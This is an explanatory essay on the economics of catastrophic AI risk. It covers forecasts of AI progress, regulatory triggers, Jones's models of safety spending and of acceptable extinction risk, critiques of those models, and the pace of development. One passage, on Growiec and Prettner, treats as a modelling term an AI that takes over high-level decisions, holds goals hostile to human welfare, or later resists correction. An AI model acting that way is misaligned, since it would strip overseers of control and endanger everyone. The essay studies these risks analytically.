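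EconoTimes' *Models Point to Rate Expectations Behind Much of Treasury Yield Rise* (2026) describes another approach, taken by the economist Tom Lawler. Three statistical models attributed much of the year's rise in Treasury yields to higher expected short-term rates, and little of it to inflation. Expectations of faster growth would produce this pattern, but so would expectations of a stricter central bank. For now, real rates rule out little beyond a confident and widely shared belief in an imminent boom.

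### What the surveys found

Surveys can separate questions that an interest rate combines. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy organisations, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The results are in Karger, Kuusela and colleagues' *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026).

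The economists gave a 14 percent chance to a scenario of exceptionally rapid AI progress. In that scenario, they expected much faster growth, more unequal wealth and a large fall in the share of people working or looking for work. Karger and colleagues found that most of the experts' disagreement was about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less of it was about how soon it would arrive. Better forecasts of AI capabilities would therefore leave much of the disagreement unresolved.

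The groups also wanted different policies. Experts strongly favoured targeted measures such as retraining workers, while the public supported those measures and also a job guarantee and a universal basic income.

### How good past forecasts were

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, the people with the best records on geopolitical questions, and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but also expected slower progress than occurred.

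| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| AI researchers in 2024: AI solves a famous open maths problem around 2054 | September 2026 |
| Todd: 32 percent on FrontierMath, a hard maths test, by the end of 2026 | 94 percent by September 2026 |
| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic together earn 90 billion dollars a year by the end of 2026 | 100 billion by July 2026 |
| Most forecasters: no large effect on GDP or employment yet | Correct |

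Forecasters greatly underestimated how quickly AI's capabilities would improve, but they were about right that it would have little effect on the economy by now (last row). This is consistent with the survey finding that capability and economic effect are separate questions.

Optimists' forecasts have also been wrong. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 percent of the pace predicted in their own scenario of very fast progress. They later raised this to about 75 percent. Todd thinks that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and that what they promised within six months usually took six to eighteen. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) reports a worse record. Four of the five prominent predictions it had settled by August had failed, including one that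 AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. However, the site picks the most attention-getting claims, which are more likely than most to be exaggerated.

Todd's results are also less independent than they look. AI improved faster than its earlier trend during these 18 months, and a forecaster who missed that one change would have underestimated progress on almost every question. Todd says he made this mistake and had corrected it by the end of 2025. A policymaker who now moves every forecast earlier may be correcting an error that good forecasters have already fixed.

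### Using forecasts that disagree

Planning for the average forecast can leave a regulator unprepared if a dangerous capability arrives early. Suppose a regulator needs two years to set up tests for such a capability. Forecasters give a 25 percent chance that it arrives in two years, 50 percent that it arrives in six and 25 percent that it arrives in fourteen. The average is seven years, but the regulator would need to start now to have the tests ready for the earliest date.

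If the regulator aims to be ready in seven years, it can expect to spend 1.75 years without tests it needs and another 1.75 idle years, with tests it does not need yet. If it starts now, it is never late but can expect five idle years. Starting now is better whenever a year without needed tests is at least twice as bad as an idle year. (The figures are invented.) The regulator only has to decide whether the early date is likely enough to justify the cost of preparing, not which forecaster is right.

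Preparation costs little compared with rules that restrict developers. A government can make those rules take effect after a measured event instead of on a set date. For example, a law could specify in advance what happens when an independent evaluator finds that a model can complete tasks of a certain length. People who expect this in 2027 and people who expect it in 2040 can support the same law, because the second group believes it will cost nothing for years.

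The trigger has to come early enough to leave time to act. Suppose the danger begins when models can do tasks that take a person 2,000 hours, and the regulator needs 12 months' notice. At the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of tasks models can do grows tenfold in a year, so the trigger should be 200 hours. The regulator would get two years' notice if progress slowed to half that pace, but only six months if the pace doubled. A second trigger tied to the speed of progress would guard against such short notice.

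Scores on FrontierMath rose from 40 percent at the end of 2025 to 94 percent nine months later, so a trigger at 50 percent would have given little warning. Developers may also keep their best models for internal use, where outside evaluators can test them only with permission. Evaluators need a legal right to test such models for a trigger to work, and using several measures that a developer cannot easily game all at once is safer than using one.

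Forecasts are still needed to choose the threshold and to judge whether the planned response would work. Judging the response requires conditional forecasts, such as how likely an accident is if a law passes. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but lists conditional questions among the remaining challenges. Conditional forecasts are easy to misread because governments are more likely to pass strict laws when AI already looks dangerous. A forecaster may therefore correctly predict more accidents in the cases where a law passes, even if the law prevents some accidents.

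## Deciding how much to spend on reducing catastrophic risk

A government can use forecasts to decide when to prepare for dangerous AI, but to decide how much to spend, it has to compare the cost of safety work with the value of a slightly lower chance of disaster. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) makes this comparison for the United States. It takes the development of AI as given. Jones had examined whether AI's benefits justify the risk in an earlier paper.

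### What a small risk of death is worth

Economists convert risks into dollars with the value of a statistical life, which is what people pay to avoid a small risk of death, divided by the size of that risk. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. American agencies use figures about this size or higher to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost.

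At a value of 10 million dollars per life, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth 100,000 dollars per person. This is more than a year's GDP per person, about 85,000 dollars, but it buys protection for the rest of a person's life, which is about 40 years for the average American. Spread over two decades, it comes to between 5 and 6 percent of GDP a year. People should pay at most this much to remove the whole risk, and a real safety programme would remove only part of it.

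### The spending formula

A planner should keep spending as long as an extra dollar buys more than a dollar's worth of safety. At the best level of spending, the last dollar buys exactly one dollar's worth:

fall in risk from the last dollar × value of a life = 1

Call spending per person x. Multiplying both sides by x, and both multiplying and dividing the left side by the risk, gives:

x = effectiveness × risk × value of a life

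Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The last step is to divide both sides by yearly consumption. If people spend a share s of their income on safety and consume the rest, x divided by consumption is s/(1 − s), so:

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × (value of a life ÷ yearly consumption)

The average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so a life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption. Jones suggests 0.01 as a low figure for effectiveness and 1 percent for the risk. The right-hand side is then 0.01 × 1 percent × 180, or 1.8 percent, and s is almost the same.

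Only the figure of 180 is based on data. In slides from July 2025, Jones again gets 1.8 percent, but with ten times the effectiveness and one-tenth the risk.

### What the full model recommends

Effectiveness falls as spending rises, because the cheapest precautions come first. The full model therefore replaces the single figure for effectiveness with a curve. In the baseline, there is a 1 percent chance of extinction at the end of ten years, and spending can remove at most half of that risk. Spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, lowering the total from 1 to 0.75 percent. Spending a second year's GDP would remove half of the remaining removable risk, and so on.

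Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median answer was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question, so the 1 percent is low by comparison. In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Lashkari points to critics who think the survey's questions steer people towards worry.

The model's best level of spending is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years. The other rows change one assumption at a time:

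| Assumption | Recommended spending per year, percent of GDP |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 |
| Risk of 0.5 percent | 8.3 |
| Risk of 2 percent | 23.2 |
| Money can remove at most 20 percent of the risk | 5.9 |
| Money can remove at most 80 percent of the risk | 20.8 |
| A year's GDP removes 20 percent of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| A year's GDP removes 80 percent of the removable risk | 12.5 |
| A life is worth 5 million dollars | 8.3 |
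| A life is worth 15 million dollars | 20.2 |
| Danger comes after 5 years | 16.9 |
| Danger comes after 20 years | 10.2 |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5 |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with random values, such as a risk between 0 and 2 percent. Recommended spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs and zero in a third of them.

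The zeros come from a test of whether even the first dollar is worth spending. Write ξ (xi) for the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, and T for the number of years until the danger. Willingness to pay is the value of removing all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. It is 0.6 in the baseline, after adjustments for discounting and for the ten years that people will already have lived. The model recommends no spending if:

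ξ × T × willingness to pay < 1

The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so the best budget in the model is above zero. If spending a year's GDP removed only a tenth of the removable risk, the result would be 0.6, and the best budget would be zero.

### Counting ten years of costs

These percentages are too high for the assumptions behind them, because the model includes the benefits of ten years of spending but the cost of only one. In the baseline, spending a year's GDP costs 85,000 dollars per person and lowers the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. At 10 million dollars a life, that reduction is worth 25,000 dollars per person, less than a third of its cost. Yet the model's recommended spending totals over one and a half years' GDP, even though, by the model's own calculation, removing all of the removable risk would be worth only 0.6 of a year's GDP.

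T should not appear in the test, since a longer period of spending raises the cost as much as the benefit. Without it, the baseline scores 0.3 instead of 3, and the best budget is zero. With the same correction, the best budget falls to zero in every row of the table except the last, where it falls to a few percent of GDP. Only about 15 percent of the simulations would still favour any spending. The 1.8 percent from the simple formula is also a share of one year's GDP, so spread over ten years it is 0.18 percent a year.

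The problem is in the March 2025 version of the paper, and Jones's August 2025 slides repeat its equations and results. The abstract of Jones's chapter in the NBER book still concludes that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year can be justified in most scenarios. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, also reports the simulation average of 8 percent.

### How much safety a dollar buys

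The corrected baseline implies spending nothing because it assumes safety is extremely expensive. Nobody has shown that halving the removable risk would cost a year of American GDP, about 31 trillion dollars.

The best amount to spend depends heavily on this guess, as a case where safety is cheaper shows. With 340 million Americans and 10 million dollars a life, removing one percentage point of extinction risk is worth 34 trillion dollars. Suppose the removable risk is 0.5 points and each trillion dollars spent halves what remains. The first trillion removes 0.25 points, which is worth 8.5 trillion. The second is worth 4.25 trillion, the third 2.1 trillion and the fourth slightly over 1 trillion. A planner would stop partway through the fourth, once another dollar buys less than a dollar of safety, after spending about 360 billion dollars a year for ten years.

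| Cost of halving the removable risk | Best yearly budget, counting Americans alive today | Best yearly budget, with one future generation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion dollars | 10 billion | 12 billion |
| 100 billion | 69 billion | 85 billion |
| 1 trillion | 360 billion | 510 billion |
| 10 trillion | 240 billion | 1.8 trillion |
| 31 trillion (the baseline guess) | 0 | 590 billion |

(The sums ignore discounting and the fact that each dollar hurts more as people pay more.)

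The best budget is largest when safety is moderately expensive. If safety is cheap, a small budget removes nearly all of the removable risk, and if it is very expensive, the money does more good elsewhere. At a 1 percent risk, the benefit to Americans alive today would justify spending at most about 2 percent of GDP a year, however much safety costs. The 100 billion dollars a year that Jones calls straightforward to justify in the August slides is well below that limit. Spending that much for ten years would be worth the cost if it lowered the risk by at least about 0.03 percentage points.

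Better evidence on effectiveness would therefore be valuable, and the July slides by Jones list effectiveness as an open question. One obstacle is uncertainty about what the money would buy. Lashkari points out that most proposals for reducing the risk would also change how companies develop AI. If a developer holds back a model for six months, most of the cost is the lost use of the model, which an analyst who counts only research budgets would miss.

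Lashkari also suggests that planners who do not trust any single probability could prepare for the worst one they find plausible. This favours a large budget if they are unsure about the size of the risk. But if they are unsure whether safety work does any good, the worst case is that it does none, and planners following the same rule would spend nothing. They therefore still need evidence about which precautions work.

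### Current spending

The best public record of safety grants is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which lists the main funders and what they give. Its figures add up to about $566 million in 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving accounts for over half of the 2026 total. Some grants pass through two funders and are counted twice, and many figures are estimates.

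The total leaves out spending by governments and by developers' own safety teams. Government spending may be substantial, since *A genealogy of AI safety* finds that it overtook philanthropy around 2023. Deciding what to count is also hard. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research* (2026), by a contractor who surveyed the field, describes a programme for young researchers in which only 10 to 25 percent of the work concerns AI.

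Even if true total spending is ten times the grants, it is under 0.1 percent of American GDP. Grants of 1.85 billion dollars pay for themselves if they lower the chance of extinction by one in 1.8 million. Spending 20 billion dollars a year for ten years would need to lower it by about one in 17,000 to do the same. Those thresholds are low for anyone who thinks the risk is near 1 percent and that safety research works at all, so the case for spending more than today is much stronger than the case for spending 8 percent of GDP.

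But extra money may not quickly produce extra safety. MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that safety organisations lack senior researchers who can supervise junior ones. Funders are similarly short of grantmakers. In a recruitment post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving estimates that a new grantmaker would move more than 30 million dollars in the first year, and that without that hire the money would usually sit unspent for another year.

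A commenter on the post doubted this and named five organisations that could each use another $10 million. The reply was that some of them might already have a grant on the way, while others could use the money well but not well enough to meet Coefficient Giving's standard.

A shortage of people is a reason to raise budgets gradually and spend some of the money on training. It does much less to limit spending on chips, computer security or compensation for delayed releases. The figures Manifund collected imply that grants will more than triple in a year, which will test how much money the field can absorb.

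### From small risks to extinction

The value of a statistical life comes from people's choices about small risks to themselves, such as whether to buy a safer car. It is doubtful that the same value applies to extinction, because people cannot pay more than they have, so the value must fall for large risks. Someone who pays 1,000 dollars to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of death cannot pay at the same rate, 10 million dollars, to avoid certain death. This limit matters moderately at a risk of 1 percent and would matter a great deal at 20 percent.

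Extinction also kills everyone at once, and society may not value that as the sum of individual deaths. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, looks for evidence in US spending on asteroid defense. NASA has tracked large asteroids for years, and in 2022 it changed the path of one in a test. Chevalier puts the cost at no more than $3 billion and guesses that the work halved the annual risk of an impact fatal to much of the country, from 2.4 in a million. Over ten years, that saves about 4,000 American lives on average, which implies a value of only $750,000 per life.

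This is weak evidence that people care less about extinction. In a 2023 poll that Chevalier cites, only 9 percent of Americans thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence. She suggests that the public may find tiny probabilities hard to judge, or that countries may leave the cost to each other, since deflecting an asteroid protects everyone. The calculation also averages over all the money spent. If the first few billion dollars achieved most of the possible reduction in risk, stopping there is compatible with a high value of life.

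Valuing a life at the lower figure of 0.75 million dollars would still justify more AI safety spending if safety is cheap. The best budget is about 31 billion dollars a year if each halving of the removable risk costs 100 billion dollars, but zero if it costs 1 trillion dollars.

Jones's second piece of evidence is the Covid-19 pandemic. The United States lost nearly 4 percent of GDP while people avoided a disease that killed about 0.3 percent of those who caught it, and he argues that AI is at least as dangerous. Chevalier objects that people who stayed at home mainly protected themselves, whereas safety research in one country protects everyone. Lashkari adds that the deaths and the costs were much clearer for Covid-19 than for AI.

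Jones accepts that the pandemic was short and that few people think 4 percent was the right amount. The short duration matters more, because 4 percent of GDP in one year, spread over a decade, is 0.4 percent a year. That is about 120 billion dollars a year, close to the August figure and far below the model's recommendations.

### Future generations

Some philosophers, known as longtermists, argue that the interests of the trillions of people who might be born in the future should dominate the decision. Jones argues that longtermism is unnecessary here, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis can justify large budgets for the sake of people alive today. He reports that Shulman and Thornley agree in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*

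Concern for future generations can raise the best safety budget a little or a lot, depending on how much safety costs. Jones tests a modest concern by adding one future generation as large as today's population and counting each new life as worth twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old, which triples the value of survival. If halving the removable risk costs $100 billion, this raises the best budget only from $69 billion to $85 billion a year. If it costs $31 trillion, the best budget rises from zero to $590 billion a year.

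If each halving of the risk costs less than about 12 trillion dollars, a government that cares only about its present citizens should pay for some safety work. At higher costs, the case for spending depends on counting future generations or people in other countries, whom the calculation leaves out. A government that counted everyone alive today would accept a higher cost even if it gave no weight to future generations.

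## Weighing faster growth against the risk of extinction

Whether AI is worth its risks is a separate question from how much to spend on making it safe. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) looks for the largest extinction risk people should accept in exchange for AI's benefits. The final version appeared in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024, and most later work on the question starts from its model.

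### The cut-off risk

A social planner chooses once, either to adopt advanced AI for good or never to use it. Without AI, consumption per person grows by 2 percent a year. With AI it grows by 10 percent, but there is some chance that everyone dies at the moment of adoption. Adoption is worthwhile if the value of life with AI, multiplied by the chance of surviving, is more than the value of life without it. The highest acceptable risk is therefore:

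accepted risk = 1 − (value of life without AI ÷ value of life with AI)

The value of life here means everyone's welfare added up over the future, with death counted as zero. Jones sets the scale by spreading the usual value of a statistical life, 10 million dollars, over 40 remaining years, which makes a year of life worth 250,000 dollars. That is about six times the 40,000 dollars Jones assumes for a year's consumption, so a year of life today scores 6. Discounting and ordinary deaths each reduce the weight on the future by 1 percent a year.

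When gamma is 2, a year of life is worth 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. Over the whole future, this adds up to 325 per person without AI and 341.7 with it. The highest acceptable risk of extinction is therefore 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9 percent.

Jones repeats the calculation for other values of gamma, for an AI that makes consumption infinite overnight, and for an AI that also halves the death rate:

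| Gamma | 10 percent growth | Infinite consumption | 10 percent growth, half the death rate | Infinite consumption, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

(The first row stands in for a gamma of 1, where the formula changes form.)

### Why curvature matters so much

With a gamma of 2, a year of life can never be worth more than 7, however rich people become, and for the average American it is already worth 6. Even without AI, growth of 2 percent a year would double consumption in 35 years and raise that value to 6.5. AI would only move it toward 7 faster, so even infinite consumption justifies an extinction risk of no more than 7.1 percent.

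Welfare has no upper limit when gamma is 1. Each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare as the last, so faster growth keeps raising welfare indefinitely. At a gamma of 1 or below, the planner would accept any risk of extinction short of certainty to get infinite consumption. Jones finds this implication unappealing and thinks that is consistent with economists' usual preference for higher values of gamma.

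The evidence on gamma does not settle the matter. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider values from 0.7 to 2 reasonable in light of empirical estimates and prefer 1.5, which would give a cut-off of about 10 percent in Jones's model. The bond-market regressions by Chow and colleagues implied a gamma of only about 0.5. But those regressions measure how people shift consumption between years, while gamma here also has to describe how they feel about risking everyone's lives. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that their formula ties the two attitudes together, though someone could easily tolerate an uneven income and still refuse to take that risk.

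The ceiling may also rise. Houlden (2024), an extension of *The AI Dilemma*, cites the economist Philip Trammell's point that a person with unlimited money would live better today than a thousand years ago, because there are better things to buy. If AI's inventions immediately raised the ceiling from 7 to 8, the cut-off at a gamma of 2 would rise from 4.9 to 17 percent. Estimates of gamma based on what people buy now cannot rule this out.

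### Longer lives

Extra years of life remain very valuable even to people who are too rich to benefit much from extra consumption. Jones therefore considers an AI that also halves the yearly death rate from 1 to 0.5 percent, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. At a gamma of 2, this raises the accepted risk of extinction from 4.9 to 29 percent.

Most of that figure comes from the fall in the death rate. Future welfare used to lose 2 percent of its weight each year, 1 percent from discounting and 1 percent from deaths, and now it loses 1.5 percent. If consumption didn't matter at all, the cut-off would be 1 − 1.5/2, or 25 percent. That is why the last two columns of the table barely change between a gamma of 2 and 3.

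This is the best argument for accepting a substantial risk, but it assumes that every medical advance requires the dangerous AI. If safer, specialised tools could deliver half of the fall in the death rate, the cut-off would drop to 18 percent, because life without the dangerous AI would be better. If they could deliver all of it, the cut-off would be about 4 percent. A developer who defends a risky system by citing cures for cancer needs to show that the cures depend on that system.

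If safer AI could raise growth to 5 percent a year without changing the death rate, a planner with a gamma of 2 would accept only a 1.7 percent risk of extinction to raise growth from 5 to 10 percent.

### Catastrophes that come later

In Jones's model, the danger passes as soon as people have adopted AI and survived. Growiec and Prettner also consider catastrophes that come decades after adoption. Their transformative AI can do every economically valuable task better than people. They assume that growth becomes explosive only if this AI also takes over high-level decisions, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back.

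They break the risk into four probabilities: that such AI arrives (p₁), that it takes over (p₂), that its goals conflict with human welfare from the start (p₃), and, if they don't, that it later goes wrong and resists correction (p₄). An AI that people can correct is called corrigible. The chance of catastrophe is:

p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄

If each probability is 50 percent, the total is 19 percent. Like Jones, Growiec and Prettner calculate how much risk a planner would tolerate. They don't try to estimate the true figure. In the case below, growth is 1.75 percent a year without a takeover and 30 percent with one, and the discount rate is 3 percent.

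| Gamma | Highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction | Earliest acceptable date, if extinction is certain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything below 100% | 20 years |
| 1 | 45% | 42 years |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 196 years |
| 2 | 0.001% | 379 years |

In several cases in Growiec and Prettner's model, the planner would prefer that nobody ever build transformative AI. With a gamma of 2, a 0.003 percent chance of immediate extinction is enough to rule it out, whatever happens later. With a gamma of 1.5, the planner also rejects AI if the yearly risk of extinction keeps rising as consumption grows, unless that risk starts very low. The planner would accept a starting risk of roughly 0.004 percent a year, since faster growth with almost no risk must be better than slower growth with none.

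With a gamma of 1.5 or 2, these tolerances are far lower than Jones's, largely because Growiec and Prettner put a much higher value on a year of life. They measure consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to survive, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. If average consumption is 40,000 dollars a year, this means a person could survive on less than a dollar a year. With a gamma of 1.5, a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's paper, and a 40-year-old's remaining life is worth nearly 700 million dollars, far more than any government's estimate of the value of a life.

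Putting Jones's value of life into Growiec and Prettner's calculation, and changing nothing else, raises the acceptable risk at a gamma of 1.5 from 0.28 percent to 16 percent. The earliest acceptable date for certain extinction moves from 196 years away to 63. A subsistence minimum of 1,000 dollars a year would give an acceptable risk of about 10 percent. Growiec and Prettner are right that curvature makes a planner more cautious, but their preferred figures overstate the effect. The same problem affects their conclusion that the world spends far too little on AI safety, which also has other support.

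### Whose risk and whose gain

Both papers use one representative person, which hides conflicts between people's interests. With a gamma of 2, someone who consumes half the American average would accept a 10 percent risk of extinction for the faster growth in Jones's model, while someone who consumes twice the average would accept 2.4 percent, because poorer people have more to gain from growth. However, the calculation assumes that everyone's consumption grows at the same rate. A worker whose income would grow no faster with AI, and who would live no longer because of it, should accept no risk.

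The acceptable risk also depends on age. Leaving aside discounting and income, a person with 40 years to live who would gain another 40 breaks even at a 50 percent risk of extinction. A person with 10 years left and the same gain breaks even at 80 percent. A government can't decide what to do by averaging such numbers, because people who would refuse the gamble would have to take it too. Growiec and Prettner add that the decision may fall to a few company heads and politicians, whose careers suggest that they are unusually willing to take risks.

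Jones also points out that the planner treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. The cut-off would be lower for anyone who thinks the chance of extinction is worse.

One reason to think so is the loss of future generations, though its effect on the acceptable risk depends heavily on how population responds. If AI makes consumption infinite but doesn't change the death rate, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as the planner gives more weight to the distant future, because ordinary growth would eventually bring later generations close to the same ceiling on utility. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises instead. Jones finds that a planner who gives the future much more weight would accept a risk above 90 percent, even with a gamma of 3.

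The reversal comes from counting additional people. Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. Suppose, more simply, that the same number of people are born each year but live twice as long. The population doubles, and a planner who adds up everyone's welfare would accept an extinction risk of up to 50 percent. But if people who live longer have fewer children and the population stays the same size, the total number of years lived doesn't change, so this planner gains nothing from longer lives. Anyone who appeals to future generations, whether for or against taking the risk, should therefore state what they assume about births.

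### An unknown risk and a single choice

The cut-off is useful only when compared with an estimate of the actual risk, and small changes in that estimate can reverse the decision. Jones shows this with a simpler model in which the planner chooses how many years to run the AI. Growth is 10 percent a year while the AI runs and zero afterwards, and each year of use adds to the risk of extinction. The planner should stop when the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, reaches the growth rate divided by the yearly risk.

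With a yearly risk of 1 percent, that ratio is 10. If gamma is 1, the planner runs the AI for 40 years, consumption rises 55-fold, and the total chance of extinction is about one in three. If gamma is 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, consumption rises by 57 percent, and the total chance of extinction is 4 percent. With a yearly risk of 2 percent, the ratio is 5, which is less than the 6 that a year of life is already worth, so the planner never switches the AI on, even if gamma is 1. Jones made up both risk figures for illustration, and nobody can currently distinguish a 1 percent yearly risk from a 2 percent one.

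A model in which the planner must adopt AI now or never leaves out the value of waiting to learn. In such a model, only the average estimate of the risk matters. Suppose half of the experts put the risk of extinction from adopting AI at 1 percent and half at 19 percent. The average is 10 percent, so a planner with a cut-off of 4.9 percent refuses. If the planner could wait and find out which experts were right, there would be an even chance of adopting AI at a risk of 1 percent.

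Houlden's extension relaxes the single choice, partly by allowing 2 percent growth when the AI is off, so stopping gives up less growth. With a gamma close to 1, 10 percent growth while the AI runs and a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction, the best running time falls from 37 years to 15.

Houlden then lets the planner pause before using the AI. In one test, AI brings 30 percent growth, and a six-month pause lowers the yearly risk from 1 percent to either 0.95 or 0.9 percent. The pause raises welfare only if gamma is low and either the discount rate is low or the risk falls to 0.9 percent. The gain is at most 3.3 percent of the value of the future. In the other cases, delaying growth lowers welfare more than the added safety raises it.

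Another table gives the best length of pause if the yearly risk falls by 10 or 20 percent for each year of waiting. At the 10 percent rate, a five-year pause would cut a 1 percent risk to 0.6 percent. Houlden announced in August 2025 that the code behind this table had mistakenly selected pauses that were better than slightly longer or shorter ones but not the best overall. With the corrected code, pausing is worthwhile in cases the table missed. The post still shows the original table, which understates the benefit of pausing in the model.

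### Is growth the right benefit?

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) object to treating growth as the benefit to aim for. They belong to the post-growth school, which rejects GDP growth as a goal for wealthy countries. In their view, extra income does little for wellbeing once people's needs are met, and economic activity is closely tied to energy and material use, so explosive growth could be an environmental disaster. They want AI developers to aim for enough for everyone within environmental limits, with caps on resource use.

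Jones's model already contains much of this argument. With a gamma of 2 or 3, extra consumption is worth little to the rich, which makes the planner cautious. If extra income were worth nothing, the planner would accept no risk for growth alone. The objection therefore strengthens the case for caution in rich countries. It is weaker for people whose needs are not yet met, and O'Neill and colleagues direct their criticism of growth at wealthy nations.

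The objection does not refute the mortality argument. In Jones's model, halving the death rate would justify an extinction risk of up to 25 percent even if income didn't count. O'Neill and colleagues accept that AI could bring medical breakthroughs that dramatically improve health. Their better answer is that people could get much of the medical benefit from AI tools that don't act on their own, such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. The acceptable risk depends heavily on how much of the benefit such tools can provide, which is an empirical question.

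O'Neill and colleagues also argue that building advanced AI in a growth-oriented economy would train it to pursue growth, possibly at humanity's expense. This doesn't follow, because developers reward models for completing particular tasks and pleasing their graders, and a model can learn dangerous goals from that in any economic system. But the profit motive does affect how careful developers are, so it is wrong to treat the risk as fixed, as the cut-off calculation does.

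## Setting the pace of development

The risk from AI depends partly on how fast developers advance it. Slowing down delays the benefits, but it gives people time to learn about the dangers and reduce them.

### The value of waiting

Suppose, using invented figures, that a new AI capability has a 90 percent chance of being safe. If it is safe, it is worth 100 billion dollars a year for ten years. If it is dangerous, releasing it does 5 trillion dollars of irreversible harm. Releasing it now has an expected value of 0.9 × 1,000 − 0.1 × 5,000, or 400 billion dollars. If a year of study would reveal whether the capability is dangerous, waiting is worth 0.9 × 900, or 810 billion dollars, because the government would release the capability only if it were safe. Waiting is therefore better by 410 billion dollars, even though releasing it now has a positive expected value.

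*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models how quickly society should adopt a new technology that could cause harm. In the model, gradual adoption is best because the harm may be irreversible and society learns about it over time. A government that could undo the harm would have less reason to wait, since it could release the capability, watch what happens and withdraw it if necessary.

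Sometimes people discover a danger only by using the technology. Gans (2025) examines this case in *How Learning about Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. In the example, if a year of study teaches nothing, waiting has an expected value of 310 billion dollars, less than releasing at once. But if a trial with 5 percent of users would reveal the danger while doing 5 percent of the harm, the trial is worth about 790 billion dollars. Gradual adoption can therefore be a good policy whether people learn from study or from use.

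*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both kinds of learning. In its model, the developer may know more than the regulator and may care less about harm to others. The paper recommends an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the developer can scale up the technology in each period. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it ran the project itself, and adjusts it as evidence comes in. The developer remains free to go slower than the cap allows.

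For example, the cap might allow a developer to serve 10 million users this year. If the developer stops at 2 million, it has probably seen something worrying in its own tests. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that the developer is at least as willing to take risks as society, so whenever the developer prefers to hold back, society benefits too. The regulator therefore does at least as well as if it had made every decision itself, and no other rule has a better worst case. They also prove that, among the rules with this guarantee, the speed limit is the only one the regulator never has a reason to abandon halfway.

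The guarantee depends on how much the regulator knows, since a regulator with little information may set the cap far too high or too low. The model also has only one developer, so it leaves out the pressure to keep up with rivals.

### Dangers that come with time and with each advance

Some dangers add up over time, and others come with each advance. Storing old explosives is dangerous for as long as they stay in the warehouse, while moving them is dangerous once per trip. In AI, state risk is the danger of having a model of a given capability in the world, and it accumulates every month. Step risk is the danger of training a more capable model whose properties nobody knows yet. (As Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) notes, Bostrom introduced the distinction, and Ord calls step risk "transition risk".)

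Slowing down adds months of state risk but does not remove any steps. Suppose developers pass through five levels of capability. Reaching each level carries a 1 percent risk, and each month spent there adds 0.2 percent. If nothing else changes, doubling the time at each level raises the total risk. If safety research lowers both risks at a rate of 10 percent a month, doubling the time reduces it:

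| Months at each level | Total risk without safety progress | Total risk with safety progress |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.0% | 4.6% |
| 6 | 11.0% | 4.0% |
| 12 | 17.0% | 3.4% |

(The figures are invented, and the totals are sums of monthly and step risks, slightly above the true probabilities.)

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) gives one reason why faster growth could make humanity safer. Stopping technological progress is safe only if no dangerous technology exists yet. Once one exists, faster progress shortens the time spent at each dangerous level of technology and brings forward inventions that reduce the danger.

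Their other reason is that richer people pay more for safety, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. Risk could therefore rise and then fall as technology improves, much as pollution often rises when a country industrialises and falls when it can afford cleaner factories. In the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk and growth* (2019), Aschenbrenner suggests humanity may be in a "time of perils", able to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend much on safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may be high, so up to that rate, faster growth makes people both richer and safer.

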